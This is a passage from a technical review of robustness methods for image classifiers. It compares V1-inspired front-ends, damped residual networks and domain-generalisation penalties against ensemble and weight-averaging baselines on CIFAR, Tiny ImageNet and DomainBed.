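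The smoothing layer made dropout much more efficient. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 with smoothing and two dropout passes matched the log-likelihood of the same network with 50 passes and no smoothing. Smoothing raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.9% with 50 passes, and from 77.9% to 78.9% in a network without dropout. It also improved the log-likelihood on corrupted CIFAR-100 images at every ensemble size tested. Its effect on calibration was less consistent, and calibration got worse in several of the larger networks.

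Park and Kim argue that smoothing works because it acts as an ensemble. They base this on the fact that smoothing and ensembles both reduce the variance of feature maps, filter out fine-grained signals, and make the training loss change more smoothly as the weights change. They describe these properties as necessary conditions for an ensemble, but something can meet necessary conditions without being an ensemble. Any blur removes fine-grained signals, and that alone would help against fine-grained noise, so the shared properties don't show that acting as an ensemble causes the gain.

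One of their smaller experiments is more informative because it happens to test models with and without the layer, each with and without averaging, so the two effects can be separated. They moved CIFAR-10 images in small steps and recorded how often a ResNet-18 kept the same prediction from one step to the next.

| | One network | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| Without smoothing | 97.9% (A) | 98.7% (B) |
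| With smoothing | 98.2% (C) | 98.9% (D) |

Blurring feature maps was already an established way to make networks less sensitive to small shifts of the image. On a direct measure of this invariance, smoothing gained 0.3 points, while the ensemble, which has no mechanism for it, gained 0.8. Studies that measure invariance directly therefore still need an ensemble baseline, since averaging over seeds improves that measurement too.

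Smoothing still added 0.2 points to the ensemble. If it had only reduced the variance between seeds, its gain should have shrunk to a fifth, or 0.06 points, under the $F+V/M$ rule. The comparison is rough, because the rule holds exactly only for squared error and Park and Kim give no spread for these figures. Still, it suggests that smoothing corrects some instability that all seeds share, as the older explanation based on image movement would predict. Park and Kim reject that explanation for the gains in accuracy, because blurring alone made some architectures less accurate until they also limited the range of the values. Both findings could be right if the blur makes the network less sensitive to movement and the limit on values accounts for part of the accuracy.

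## A layer modelled on the visual cortex

Park and Kim's experiment with shifted images had all four cells, but its layer was a simple blur and the differences were only a few tenths of a point. Baidya and colleagues made a much bigger change by putting a model of the primary visual cortex in front of a standard network. They tested it on all 15 common corruptions, along with ensembles of both kinds of network. Their tables make it possible to separate the effect of the front-end from that of averaging.

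### How the VOneBlock works

The front-end is the VOneBlock from *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Dapello, Marques and colleagues had found that, among 30 networks, those whose internal responses better predicted recordings from neurons in macaque V1 tended to be harder to fool with tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image (r = 0.85). They therefore replaced the first layers of a standard network with a fixed model of V1 and called the result a VOneNet.

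The block first compares every part of the image with 512 Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

$$g(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x'+\varphi)$$

Here $x'$ and $y'$ are coordinates rotated to the filter's orientation, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set its size, $f$ is its spatial frequency (how closely the stripes are packed) and $\varphi$ sets the position of the stripes. The filter responds strongly wherever the image has an edge or texture with the same orientation and scale. An ordinary network learns its filters during training, but the VOneBlock draws its filter parameters at random from distributions measured in V1 neurons and keeps them fixed throughout training.

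Half of the 512 channels then imitate *simple cells*, which pass on positive responses and turn negative ones into zero. The other half imitate *complex cells*. *Perception of visual noise patterns depends on correlations produced in V1*, a simulation study that reuses the block, describes each complex cell as squaring the responses of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart and adding the results. If the image contains matching stripes, the two responses are roughly $r\cos\theta$ and $r\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the exact position of the stripes. The sum of their squares is $r^2$ whatever $\theta$ is, so the complex cells have a built-in, approximate invariance to small shifts of the image.

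Next comes noise. Real neurons answer the same picture with a different number of electrical spikes each time, and the variance of the count is about equal to its mean. To imitate this, the block replaces each response $a$ with

$$a+\sqrt{a}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Dapello, Marques and colleagues scale the responses so that the average one is 0.324 spikes. At that level the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, which is larger than the response itself. It stays on after training, so the same photograph can get a different answer on each pass.

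Finally, a trainable layer compresses the 512 channels to the number that the removed layers produced, and the rest of the standard network processes the result.

Placing the block in front of a ResNet-50 raised accuracy on ImageNet under weak and moderate adversarial attacks from 16.4% to 51.1%. Accuracy on common corruptions rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 75.6% to 71.7%. A version trained without the noise scored 30.6 points lower under attack but 1.5 points higher on corrupted images. The noise therefore accounts for most of the block's gain against attacks.

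### The experiment on Tiny ImageNet

Baidya and colleagues worked with Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, and with ResNet18, an 18-layer network. They call the version with the block VOneResNet18. Besides the standard block they built seven variants:

- three that keep only filters of low, middle or high spatial frequency
- one with only simple cells and one with only complex cells
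- one with half the usual noise and one with none

They then formed three ensembles of eight networks each. The first used eight seeds of ResNet18, the second used eight seeds of the standard VOneResNet18, and the third used one network for each of the eight versions of the block. Each ensemble averages its networks' raw class scores. Converting that average to probabilities gives the normalised geometric mean of the networks' probabilities, the combination for which Wood and colleagues proved that averaging improves the cross-entropy loss.

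The standard ResNet18 had to be modified to make the comparison fair. It normally reduces an image's resolution by a factor of four in its first few operations, which suits large photographs but leaves a 64-pixel image with only 16 by 16 positions. The VOneBlock, as adapted to Tiny ImageNet, reduces resolution by a factor of two. When Baidya and colleagues gave the standard network the same factor, its accuracy on clean images rose from 50.45% to 58.93%. A VOneResNet18 gets 52.3%, which is almost two points above the unmodified ResNet18 but more than six below the one with matching resolution. Comparing it only with the unmodified network would have made the VOneBlock seem to improve clean accuracy.

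Parameter counts are also nearly equal. The compression layer has 512 × 64 = 32,768 trainable weights, compared with 9,408 in the first convolution of a ResNet18 and about 11 million in the whole network. But the block needs more computation per image, because it has 512 channels instead of 64.

### The four cells

The table gives accuracy in percent. Each corruption figure is an unweighted mean, computed from the results that Baidya and colleagues report for each corruption type. The differences below are based on the unrounded means.

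| | Clean | All 15 corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one ResNet18 | 58.9 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 25.5 | 27.2 |
| B: eight ResNet18 seeds | 62.9 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 19.6 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| C: one VOneResNet18 | 52.3 | 24.5 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
| D: eight VOneResNet18 seeds | 56.8 | 27.9 | 33.5 | 22.2 | 27.4 | 30.0 |
| Eight variants of the block | 59.3 | 31.0 | 34.6 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 |

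The usual comparison between single networks, C against A, favours the block by 1.4 points. The standard ensemble beats the single network with the block by 0.8 points. When both sides are ensembles of eight networks, the block leads by 2.6 points. If the layer only reduced the variance between seeds, ensembling would have removed most of its lead, but the lead nearly doubled.

Part of the growth probably has little to do with what the block detects. An ensemble of eight VOneResNet18s averages over eight independent draws of the block's noise, and the standard networks have no such noise. Each new seed also draws a new set of Gabor filters, so each network in the ensemble filters the image differently. Baidya and colleagues don't report results from running one VOneResNet18 eight times on each image and averaging the outputs, which would show how much the noise matters. They also don't report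 results for an ensemble of networks trained without the noise, which would be an even better test.

The VOneResNet18 ensemble is less accurate on clean images than even a single ResNet18 (56.8% against 58.9%), but it is 4.8 points more accurate on corrupted ones. Standard models that are less accurate on clean images usually do worse on corrupted images too. If that holds here, the ensemble's effective robustness is more than 4.8 points. The ResNet18 ensemble is still the better choice when most images will be clean, because it classifies 62.9% of clean images correctly.

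The paper's abstract reports a 38% improvement for the ensemble of variants. This is the mean of four relative gains over a single ResNet18: 60% on noise, 51% on blur, 17% on weather and 22% on digital corruptions. In absolute terms, the gain is 7.8 points, from 23.2% to 31.0%. About 2.2 of those points come from averaging eight standard networks, 2.6 from adding the block to all eight, and 3.0 from using eight versions of the block instead of one. The mean relative gain falls to 26% when the baseline is an ensemble of eight ResNet18s.

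### Tolerance of noise or general invariance

The block's lead of 2.6 points at equal ensemble size is uneven across corruption types. It leads by 9.7 points on noise, 2.6 on blur and 0.5 on digital corruptions, and trails by 0.6 on weather. Three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise, and they account for three quarters of the overall lead. A network that had become insensitive to irrelevant changes in general should improve on a wider range of corruptions.

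The single networks with different versions of the block help to find the cause.

| Version of the block | Clean | All 15 corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.3 | 24.5 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
| Half noise | 54.4 | 25.1 | 28.1 | 19.6 | 25.8 | 27.9 |
| No noise | 56.0 | 24.1 | 24.2 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Low frequencies only | 39.0 | 27.3 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 19.0 | 26.6 |
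| Middle frequencies only | 49.3 | 30.0 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 25.7 | 32.0 |
| High frequencies only | 54.6 | 22.8 | 26.2 | 16.6 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Simple cells only | 52.8 | 26.4 | 32.0 | 21.6 | 25.3 | 28.0 |
| Complex cells only | 47.9 | 19.2 | 24.3 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 22.1 |

A single VOneResNet18 beats ResNet18 on noisy images by 7.7 points with its noise and by 2.6 points without it. About two thirds of the advantage on these images therefore seems to come from training with noise, a familiar technique that doesn't require a model of the brain. Baidya and colleagues also tested this technique directly by adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images of an ordinary ResNet18. That network improved on noise and blur, the same two categories in which the block helps most. They calculated an overall gain of 11% and a 6% loss of clean accuracy. By the same kind of calculation, the standard block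 gains 9% overall and loses 11% of clean accuracy.

The noise also explains where the block fails. In the eight-seed ensembles, the block lowers accuracy by 4.6 points on fog and 4.1 on reduced contrast. Both corruptions make the differences within an image fainter and so weaken the filters' responses. A response of size $a$ carries noise of size $\sqrt{a}$, so the noise is larger relative to the response when the response is weak. Consistent with this, the version without noise gets 22.4% on fog and 9.2% on reduced contrast, close to ResNet18's 22.8% and 10.5%, whereas the standard block gets 17.7% and 6.2%.

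The result for complex cells is more surprising, because they are the part of the block with a built-in invariance. The network with only complex cells performs worst of all, four points below a ResNet18 with no block, while the network with only simple cells beats the standard block. Dapello, Marques and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet: removing the simple cells lowered accuracy on corrupted images by 4.8 points, while removing the complex cells did not lower it and may have raised it slightly. Complex cells did help against adversarial attacks in those experiments, but their built-in invariance does not produce the gain on common corruptions.

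On ImageNet, the version without noise beat the standard ResNet-50 by 2.7 points on corrupted images, so the block's filters must contribute something too. But two tests outside the corruption benchmark found little sign of a wider effect. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* added a VOneBlock to the front of an AlexNet trained partly on blurred images. This was expected to improve object recognition when only some spatial frequencies were left in the picture, but accuracy hardly changed. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* measured how sharply a network's internal representation bends as an image changes gradually. In a VOneNet, the bending increased again in the layers after the block, so a brain-like first stage did not make the later stages behave like the brain.

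### What the mixture of variants adds

Replacing eight seeds of the standard block with eight different versions raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.0% on corrupted images and from 56.8% to 59.3% on clean ones. The largest gain, 4.8 points, was on blur. Baidya and colleagues attribute the improvement to the members' diversity, since the average member is hardly better than the standard VOneResNet18 (24.9% against 24.5%).

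One member scores well above the average. A single network with only middle-frequency filters reaches 30.0%, which beats both seed ensembles and is within a point of the whole mixture. Blur removes fine detail, which this network doesn't rely on. An ensemble of eight seeds of this version would have been the natural comparison for the mixture. If averaging added 3.4 points, as it did for the standard VOneResNet18, that ensemble would reach about 33% and beat the mixture. Its clean accuracy would probably be lower than the mixture's, however, because a single middle-frequency network gets only 49.3%. The experiment therefore shows that the mixture is a good compromise between clean and corrupted images, but leaves open whether diversity itself improves robustness. Choosing the middle-frequency version after seeing these scores would also amount to tuning on the test corruptions, which the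 benchmark's rules forbid.

The mixture takes eight times as much computation to run as one network, so Baidya and colleagues tried to *distil* it into a single network (the student). The student learns to reproduce the mixture's probabilities on the training images as well as the correct labels. The table shows the results, with accuracy on corrupted images averaged as before.

| Student | Clean, before | Clean, after | Corrupted, before | Corrupted, after |
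|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 23.2 | 23.2 |
| VOneResNet18 | 52.3 | 51.9 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| VOneResNet18 without noise | 56.0 | 57.8 | 24.1 | 26.3 |

The noise-free student scores a point higher than the ensemble of eight ResNet18s on corrupted images and needs only one pass per image, although its eight teachers must be trained first. The ResNet18 student learned from the same teachers but did not become more robust, which is some of the better evidence that the block itself matters. Training another student on the ResNet18 ensemble's predictions would have shown whether the teachers needed the block too.

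### Keeping the architecture fixed

An ensemble of standard models controls for averaging but differs from the new network in many other ways. A more precise control keeps the new architecture and changes only the property that is supposed to matter. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) compares two versions of the VOneBlock on Tiny ImageNet. One draws its filter settings from the biological distributions, and the other draws each setting uniformly and independently from the same range. Both have 256 simple cells, 256 complex cells, the same number of trainable weights and no noise, so capacity, computation and averaging over noise could not explain a difference between them.

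With four seeds each, the mean accuracy on corrupted images was 22.1% for ResNet18, 21.8% for the uniform filters and 23.9% for the biological ones. The block therefore brought no benefit by itself, and the whole gain depended on the choice of filters. The biological filters did better than the uniform ones on all 15 corruptions, by 2.2 points on noise, 1.1 on blur, 2.7 on weather and 2.3 on digital corruptions. These gains were far more even than those in the noisy networks of Baidya and colleagues, and closer to what general robustness would look like. The ImageNet study had found a difference of about 1.1 points in the same direction with the noise switched on.

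The word "necessary" in the title is too strong. Uniform sampling produces combinations of frequency and size that are rare in V1, and the analysis by Barbulescu and colleagues suggests that these unusual filters dominate the signal reaching later layers. A set of filters that avoided such combinations without copying the brain might do just as well. The middle-frequency variant departs from the biological distribution and did much better than the standard block on corrupted images, though it was somewhat less accurate on clean ones.

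Barbulescu and colleagues did not train an ensemble, so it is unknown how much of the biological block's 1.7-point lead over ResNet18 would remain between two ensembles. That lead is a little smaller than the 2.2 points that Baidya and colleagues gained by averaging eight ResNet18s. Barbulescu and colleagues' four ResNet18s also averaged a full point less than the 23.2% in the 2021 table, so differences of about a point between single networks, such as the 1.4 points between C and A, are not very reliable.

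### Adding the retina

The retina block of Piper and colleagues extends the same line of work, and one of its steps has an invariance that is easy to verify. It subtracts the local average brightness $\bar x$ from each pixel value $x$ and divides by the same average:

$$x_{\text{new}}=\frac{x-\bar x}{\bar x}$$

If the light in a scene doubles, $x$ and $\bar x$ both double and the result stays the same. Other steps compare each point with its surroundings and even out differences in contrast.

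They trained four seeds of each network on Tiny ImageNet, again without noise. Mean accuracy on corrupted images, computed from their table, was 22.0% for ResNet18, 24.3% with the cortex block, 24.7% with the retina block and 26.0% with both. Clean accuracy fell from 58.0% to 55.7% with both blocks. The cortex block helped less with VGG16, an older design, where it added only half a point, while the two blocks together added 3.6.

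Piper and colleagues did not compare their networks with an ensemble either. The 2021 results can serve as a rough substitute because they come from almost the same data and training recipe. An ensemble of eight ResNet18s reached 25.3% on corrupted images, so a single network with both blocks would probably beat it, while a network with only the cortex block would not. The gain from using both blocks, 3.9 points, is also well above the 2.2 points from averaging.

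A larger version from 2025, *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, moved to full-size ImageNet photographs and restored the noise. It compared the new networks with adversarial training and with PRIME, a method that trains on randomly transformed images, but again not with an ensemble. On corrupted images, a ResNet-50 scored 38.8%, one with the cortex block 40.4% and one with both blocks 41.5%. After training with PRIME, the standard network and the one with both blocks each scored 52.6%, so the blocks added nothing on these images. They still helped on drawings, cartoons and similar pictures (44.7% against 42.6%) and under adversarial attack.

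### A damped residual network

A gain can also be far too large for averaging to explain, as one from a purely mathematical change to the network shows. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpolation between Residual and Non-Residual Networks*, started from the way a ResNet passes information forward. Each block computes a correction $f_n(x_n)$ and adds it to its input $x_n$, so the input travels on at full strength. Their version weakens it:

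$$x_{n+1}=(1-\max(0,\lambda_n))\,x_n+f_n(x_n)$$

The number $\lambda_n$ is trainable. When $\lambda_n=0$, the block is an ordinary residual block, and when $\lambda_n=1$, the direct path disappears. The idea comes from differential equations, where a term $-\lambda x$ acts like friction. Near a resting point, a small disturbance grows or shrinks at some rate $\nu$, and friction changes this rate to $\nu-\lambda$, so more disturbances die out. A network with 110 different layers is not really a system settling towards a resting point, so the argument is more a motivation than a proof.

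They tested the change on CIFAR images with four types of added noise, and averaged the predictions of five training runs for each architecture. The table gives accuracy in percent for 110-layer networks.

| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noisy | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one ResNet | 93.6 | 53.7 | 72.7 | 25.8 |
| B: five ResNets | 95.0 | 55.7 | 78.8 | 30.1 |
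| C: one damped ResNet | 92.3 | 72.7 | 70.6 | 34.6 |
| D: five damped ResNets | 94.0 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 40.7 |

One damped network is 17 points more accurate than an ensemble of five standard networks on noisy CIFAR-10 images and 4.6 points more accurate on CIFAR-100, with a fifth of the computation. When the ensembles are the same size, the lead is 20 and 11 points. As with the VOneBlock, the lead is larger between ensembles than between single networks. Yang and colleagues attribute this to damped networks being harder to train, so their training runs differ more and averaging removes more variation. Averaging barely helped against a strong adversarial attack on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 5.6% for one ResNet and 5.9% for five, compared with 31.7% for one damped network.

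Extra capacity is not a plausible explanation, because the change adds only one number per block. A variant with the same extra numbers, but a different function to keep them between zero and one, learned values close to zero and so had almost no damping. Its accuracy on noisy images was 55.0%, barely above the standard network's. The size of the damping also mattered. When the $\lambda_n$ started training between 0 and 0.1, accuracy on noisy images was 55.2%. Starting values between 0.2 and 0.25 gave the 72.7% in the table, and values between 0.3 and 0.4 gave 79.4%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93.5% to 90.6% over the same range, and at the strongest setting one run in five failed to learn anything.

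The evidence for damping is therefore much stronger than that for the VOneBlock, but it is also narrower. The test used only noise, so damping's effect on blur, fog and other corruptions is unknown. The benefit also depends on the network. In ResNeXt, a related design with parallel branches, the same change raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images only from 51.1% to 52.3%. A second form of damping, which had worked equally well in the ResNets, lowered it to 49.2%.

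## Invariance training on DomainBed

The VOneBlock and the damped ResNet change a network's architecture. Many other robustness methods keep the architecture and change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Extra capacity cannot explain these methods' gains, because the trained network has the same number of parameters as the standard model. Uneven tuning and random variation between seeds can still explain the gains, and both have large effects in this field.

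In *domain generalisation*, a network trains on images from several domains and must then classify images from a domain it has never seen. A domain is a set of images from one source or in one style. PACS, a common dataset, has 9,991 images of seven classes in four domains: art paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches. Researchers train a network on paintings, cartoons and photos and test it on sketches. They repeat this with each of the other domains held out and average the four scores. Brown fur will not identify a horse in a sketch, but researchers hope that a feature that identifies horses in all the training domains, such as their outline, will.

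### Two invariance penalties

A standard model ignores the domain labels. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. That condition is hard to impose exactly, so the usual version adds a penalty that approximates it:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{d=1}^{K}\left[R_d(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_d(wf)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right]$$

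Here $K$ is the number of training domains, $R_d$ is the average loss on domain $d$, $f$ is the network's raw class scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The number $w$ multiplies all the scores and is fixed at 1. The penalty measures how fast the loss would change if $w$ changed. If scaling the scores up or down would lower the loss in some domain, the classifier is not optimal there.

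Colored MNIST, a dataset of red and blue handwritten digits in two classes, illustrates this. The shape of the digit predicts the label with 75% accuracy in every domain. Colour predicts it with 90% accuracy in one domain and 70% in another, and in a third the relation reverses. A standard model trained on the first two domains does best by predicting from colour with 80% confidence, which is too low for one domain and too high for the other. The slopes in these domains are −0.139 and +0.139, and their mean square is 0.019. A classifier that predicts from shape with 75% confidence has a slope of zero in both domains. Its average loss is higher (0.562 against 0.500), so its IRM objective is lower than the colour classifier's only when $\lambda$ is above about 3.2.

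*CORAL*, which Sun and Saenko introduced in 2016, is a form of feature alignment. It acts on the features, the numbers that the network passes to its final layer. For each domain, it computes their mean $\mu_d$ and their covariance matrix $C_d$, which records how the features vary together. Up to constant factors, the penalty for each pair of training domains is

$$\gamma\left(\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2+\lVert C_i-C_j\rVert_F^2\right)$$

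where $\gamma$ sets the strength and the second term sums the squared differences between matrix entries. The penalty pushes the network towards features whose statistics are the same for cartoons as for photos. It takes no account of the labels, which is a weakness if the domains contain different mixes of classes. If half of the cartoons but few of the photos show horses, good features should have different averages in the two domains.

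### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of such methods, but had tested them with different networks, data and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test, DomainBed, and compared the standard model with eight specialised methods under the same conditions. DomainBed has seven datasets: PACS, Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST (digits at six angles), VLCS (four collections of photographs), OfficeHome (household and office objects in four styles), TerraIncognita (wild animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations) and DomainNet (586,575 images in six styles).

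"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters for every method and held-out domain. It trained on 80% of each training domain and kept 20% for validation. It repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, including new hyperparameters, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. On the photographs and drawings, it fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

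Someone still has to choose one of the 20 networks, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for this choice is incomplete. They compared three rules. The first picks the network with the best accuracy on validation images from the training domains. The second leaves out one training domain at a time and picks the settings that do best on the omitted domains. The third, the oracle, picks the network with the best accuracy on validation images from the test domain. A real user would not have these images, so the oracle is not a legitimate way to compare methods. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over the seven datasets.

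| Rule for choosing | Standard model | IRM | CORAL | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images from training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Omitted training domains | 63.8 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 64.7 (MMD, another form of feature alignment) |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No method beat the standard model by more than a point under any rule. The standard model also beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. The comparison with published results is less fair because most earlier work on PACS had used the smaller ResNet-18, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz name the larger network as a likely cause of the improvement.

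On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 70.2% and the standard model 58.5% with the oracle. With validation images from the training domains, they scored 51.8% and 52.0%. These results suggest that the penalty can produce networks that rely less on colour, but that the usual validation rule doesn't select them, because networks that use colour do better on the training domains. Colored MNIST is artificial, however, and on the other six datasets IRM averaged 1.8 points less than the standard model even with the oracle, so better selection would not close that gap.

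### Ensembles of six

In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) added the ensemble baseline. They used five of the datasets, leaving out the two artificial ones, and three *backbones*, pretrained networks that researchers fine-tune for a new task. ResNet-50 has 25 million parameters and was pretrained on ImageNet. ResNeXt-50 is the same size, but its pretraining also used a billion Instagram images. RegNetY-16GF has 81 million parameters and was pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images.

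For each held-out domain, they trained six standard models and averaged the raw class scores. The models differed in seed, training/validation split, dropout and weight decay, so they were somewhat more varied than the members of a strict deep ensemble. But they all started from the same pretrained weights and may have inherited the same errors.

| Backbone | One standard model | Ensemble of six | One weight-averaged model | Ensemble of six weight-averaged models |
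|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 68.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 67.7 | 71.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 70.6 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 76.6 |

Plain ensembling gained 2.8, 3.4 and 4.1 points on the three backbones. One RegNetY-16GF has about half the combined parameters of six ResNet-50s and beats them, but it was pretrained on so much more data that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

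On ResNet-50, the eight specialised methods from DomainBed average between 61.8% and 64.1% on these five datasets. The ensemble beats IRM (62.5%) by 4.3 points and CORAL, the best of the eight (64.1%), by 2.7 points. Among later methods, Fishr, which makes the gradients of different domains vary in similar ways, averages 64.0%. (Arpit and colleagues print 65.7%, but that is not the average of its five scores.) MIRO, which keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network, averages 65.9%. Only SWAD, which itself averages weights, matches the ensemble, with 66.9%.

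Averaging ordinary models, without using the domain labels, gains far more on this benchmark than either invariance penalty. However, the ensemble needs six times as much computation per prediction as CORAL, so this result does not prove that CORAL is useless.

The comparison on RegNetY-16GF is less clear because the baselines differ. The ensemble scored 74.7%, MIRO 74.1% and SWAD 73.2%, but the standard model scored 70.6% in Arpit and colleagues' experiments and only 68.0% in the experiments that produced the MIRO and SWAD figures. MIRO therefore gained 6.1 points over its baseline, and the ensemble gained 4.1. Arpit and colleagues report no results for specialised methods on ResNeXt-50.

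The ensemble's gain also varied between domains. With ResNet-50, accuracy on PACS sketches rose from 76.2% to 81.9%. On TerraIncognita, average accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, and accuracy at one camera location fell from 43.3% to 42.6%. The gain may be smaller there because an unfamiliar background causes the same errors in all six members.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

The last two columns of the table involve a different kind of average. During fine-tuning, a network's weights change at every step. Arpit and colleagues keep a running mean of them from step $t_0=100$ onwards:

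$$\hat\theta_t=\frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\sum_{s=t_0}^{t}\theta_s$$

They then validate and test the network with the weights $\hat\theta_t$. An *ensemble of averages* combines six such networks from independent runs by averaging their predictions.

Averaging the weights leaves one network, so inference takes one pass per image instead of the ensemble's six. Keeping the mean adds almost no compute to training. On ResNet-50, weight averaging came within 0.3 points of the plain ensemble, and it did better on the other two backbones.

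A single network with averaged weights can resemble an ensemble if the weights from different training steps are close together. The network's output is then almost linear in the weights, so the output at the average weights is close to the average of the outputs. The linear terms cancel because deviations from a mean sum to zero, so the difference comes mainly from the second-order term. Arpit and colleagues estimated this term for one run on TerraIncognita and found it concentrated near zero, while the class scores were much more spread out.

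This cannot be the full explanation, since weights from one run give much less varied predictions than weights from independent runs. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues suggest that the running mean also keeps the network near its pretrained weights, which may suit the test domain better than weights fitted closely to the training domains.

Weight averaging also makes it easier to choose when to stop training. A standard model's accuracy on the unseen domain swings widely during training while its validation accuracy hardly moves. At one TerraIncognita location, the rank correlation between the two accuracies was 0.21 without weight averaging and 0.90 with it. The correlation also rose in most other domains, but it fell from 0.09 to −0.38 with PACS photos held out.

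Weight averaging also improves accuracy on domains seen in training. When Arpit and colleagues trained and tested on a mixture of all four OfficeHome domains, it raised accuracy from 77.1% to 83.6%. On unseen OfficeHome domains, it raised accuracy from 66.6% to 70.6%. Because weight averaging helps at least as much on in-distribution data, it probably makes the network better in general without making it invariant to style.

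Arpit and colleagues did not ensemble any of the invariance methods, so cell D of the four-cell design is missing. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) collects ResNet-50 results that can serve as a rough substitute, with SWAD's weight averaging in place of an ensemble.

| | Without SWAD | With SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| CORAL | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| MIRO | 65.9 | 68.1 |

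CORAL adds 0.3 points without averaging and 0.4 with it, so its small benefit does not seem to duplicate that of averaging. But the standard model's average accuracy is 63.8%, 64.0% or 64.2% depending on who ran it, so a difference of 0.4 points may mean nothing. MIRO adds 1.7 points without averaging and 1.2 with it, so most of its benefit remains.

Researchers can also average the weights of separate fine-tuning runs if the runs start from the same pretrained network. DiWA does this and reaches 68.0% on ResNet-50, the same as the ensemble of averages. It needs only one pass per image but requires many training runs. Both kinds of average have since become ordinary baselines. For example, *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) compares its method with 18 models combined by their predictions, 18 combined by their weights, and CORAL, included as the strongest invariance method.

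### A stronger standard model

DomainBed tuned the learning rate, batch size, dropout and weight decay of the standard model. Teterwak and colleagues improved other parts of its training and raised the ResNet-50 average from 64.2% to 68.9%, above every specialised method in their comparison. Their version, ERM++, still minimises the average loss and does nothing to align the domains.

They removed one component at a time to measure its contribution.

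| Component removed | Average accuracy | Loss from removing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | – |
| Weight averaging | 65.9 | 3.0 |
| Better pretrained weights | 67.6 | 1.3 |
| Retraining on the validation images as well | 67.7 | 1.2 |
| Updating the normalisation layers during fine-tuning | 68.3 | 0.6 |
| Training until validation accuracy stops rising | 68.4 | 0.5 |
| Training the new final layer first | 68.7 | 0.2 |

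The losses add up to 6.8 points, more than the total gain of 4.7, so the components partly depend on one another. Tuning in the narrow sense accounts for a minority of the gain. Without weight averaging, the lead over the old standard model is 1.7 points, and even that includes the better pretrained weights. (One entry in that row seems to be a misprint. The PACS score of 72.3% does not fit the printed average, which implies about 82%.)

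ERM++ also starts from a pretrained network that has some invariance to image distortions, though not to the domains in DomainBed. The weights come from AugMix, a procedure that trains a network to give consistent answers to an image and to distorted copies of it. Someone who used ERM++ as a control for invariance would have to give the new method the same starting weights.

Starting weights affect accuracy more than most of the methods do. In a separate comparison of pretrained ResNet-50s, AugMix weights averaged 68.4% and weights from a recipe designed for high ImageNet accuracy averaged 62.3%, although the second network was more accurate on ImageNet (80.4% against 79.0%). This six-point gap is larger than the gain from any invariance penalty on DomainBed.

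Other methods also add less to a stronger baseline. MIRO added 1.7 points to the old standard model but only 0.5 to ERM++. DiWA's gain fell from 3.8 points to 0.4, as one would expect, because ERM++ already averages its weights.

Larger pretraining sets also make it less clear what the benchmark measures. Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of web images, for 200 random images from each dataset. They found near-exact copies of 8% of the sampled images from OfficeHome, 9% from PACS and 7.5% from DomainNet. Such a collection probably contains many sketches, so holding out sketches during fine-tuning no longer makes them new to a backbone pretrained on it.

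### Mixtures of experts

More recent methods have changed the architecture again, which brings back the question of capacity. In a *mixture of experts*, several small networks, the experts, process the same features, and a router decides how much each contributes for a given image. With $\pi_m(x)$ for the router's weight on expert $m$ and $z^{(m)}(x)$ for that expert's output, the combined output is

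$$z(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m(x)\,z^{(m)}(x)$$

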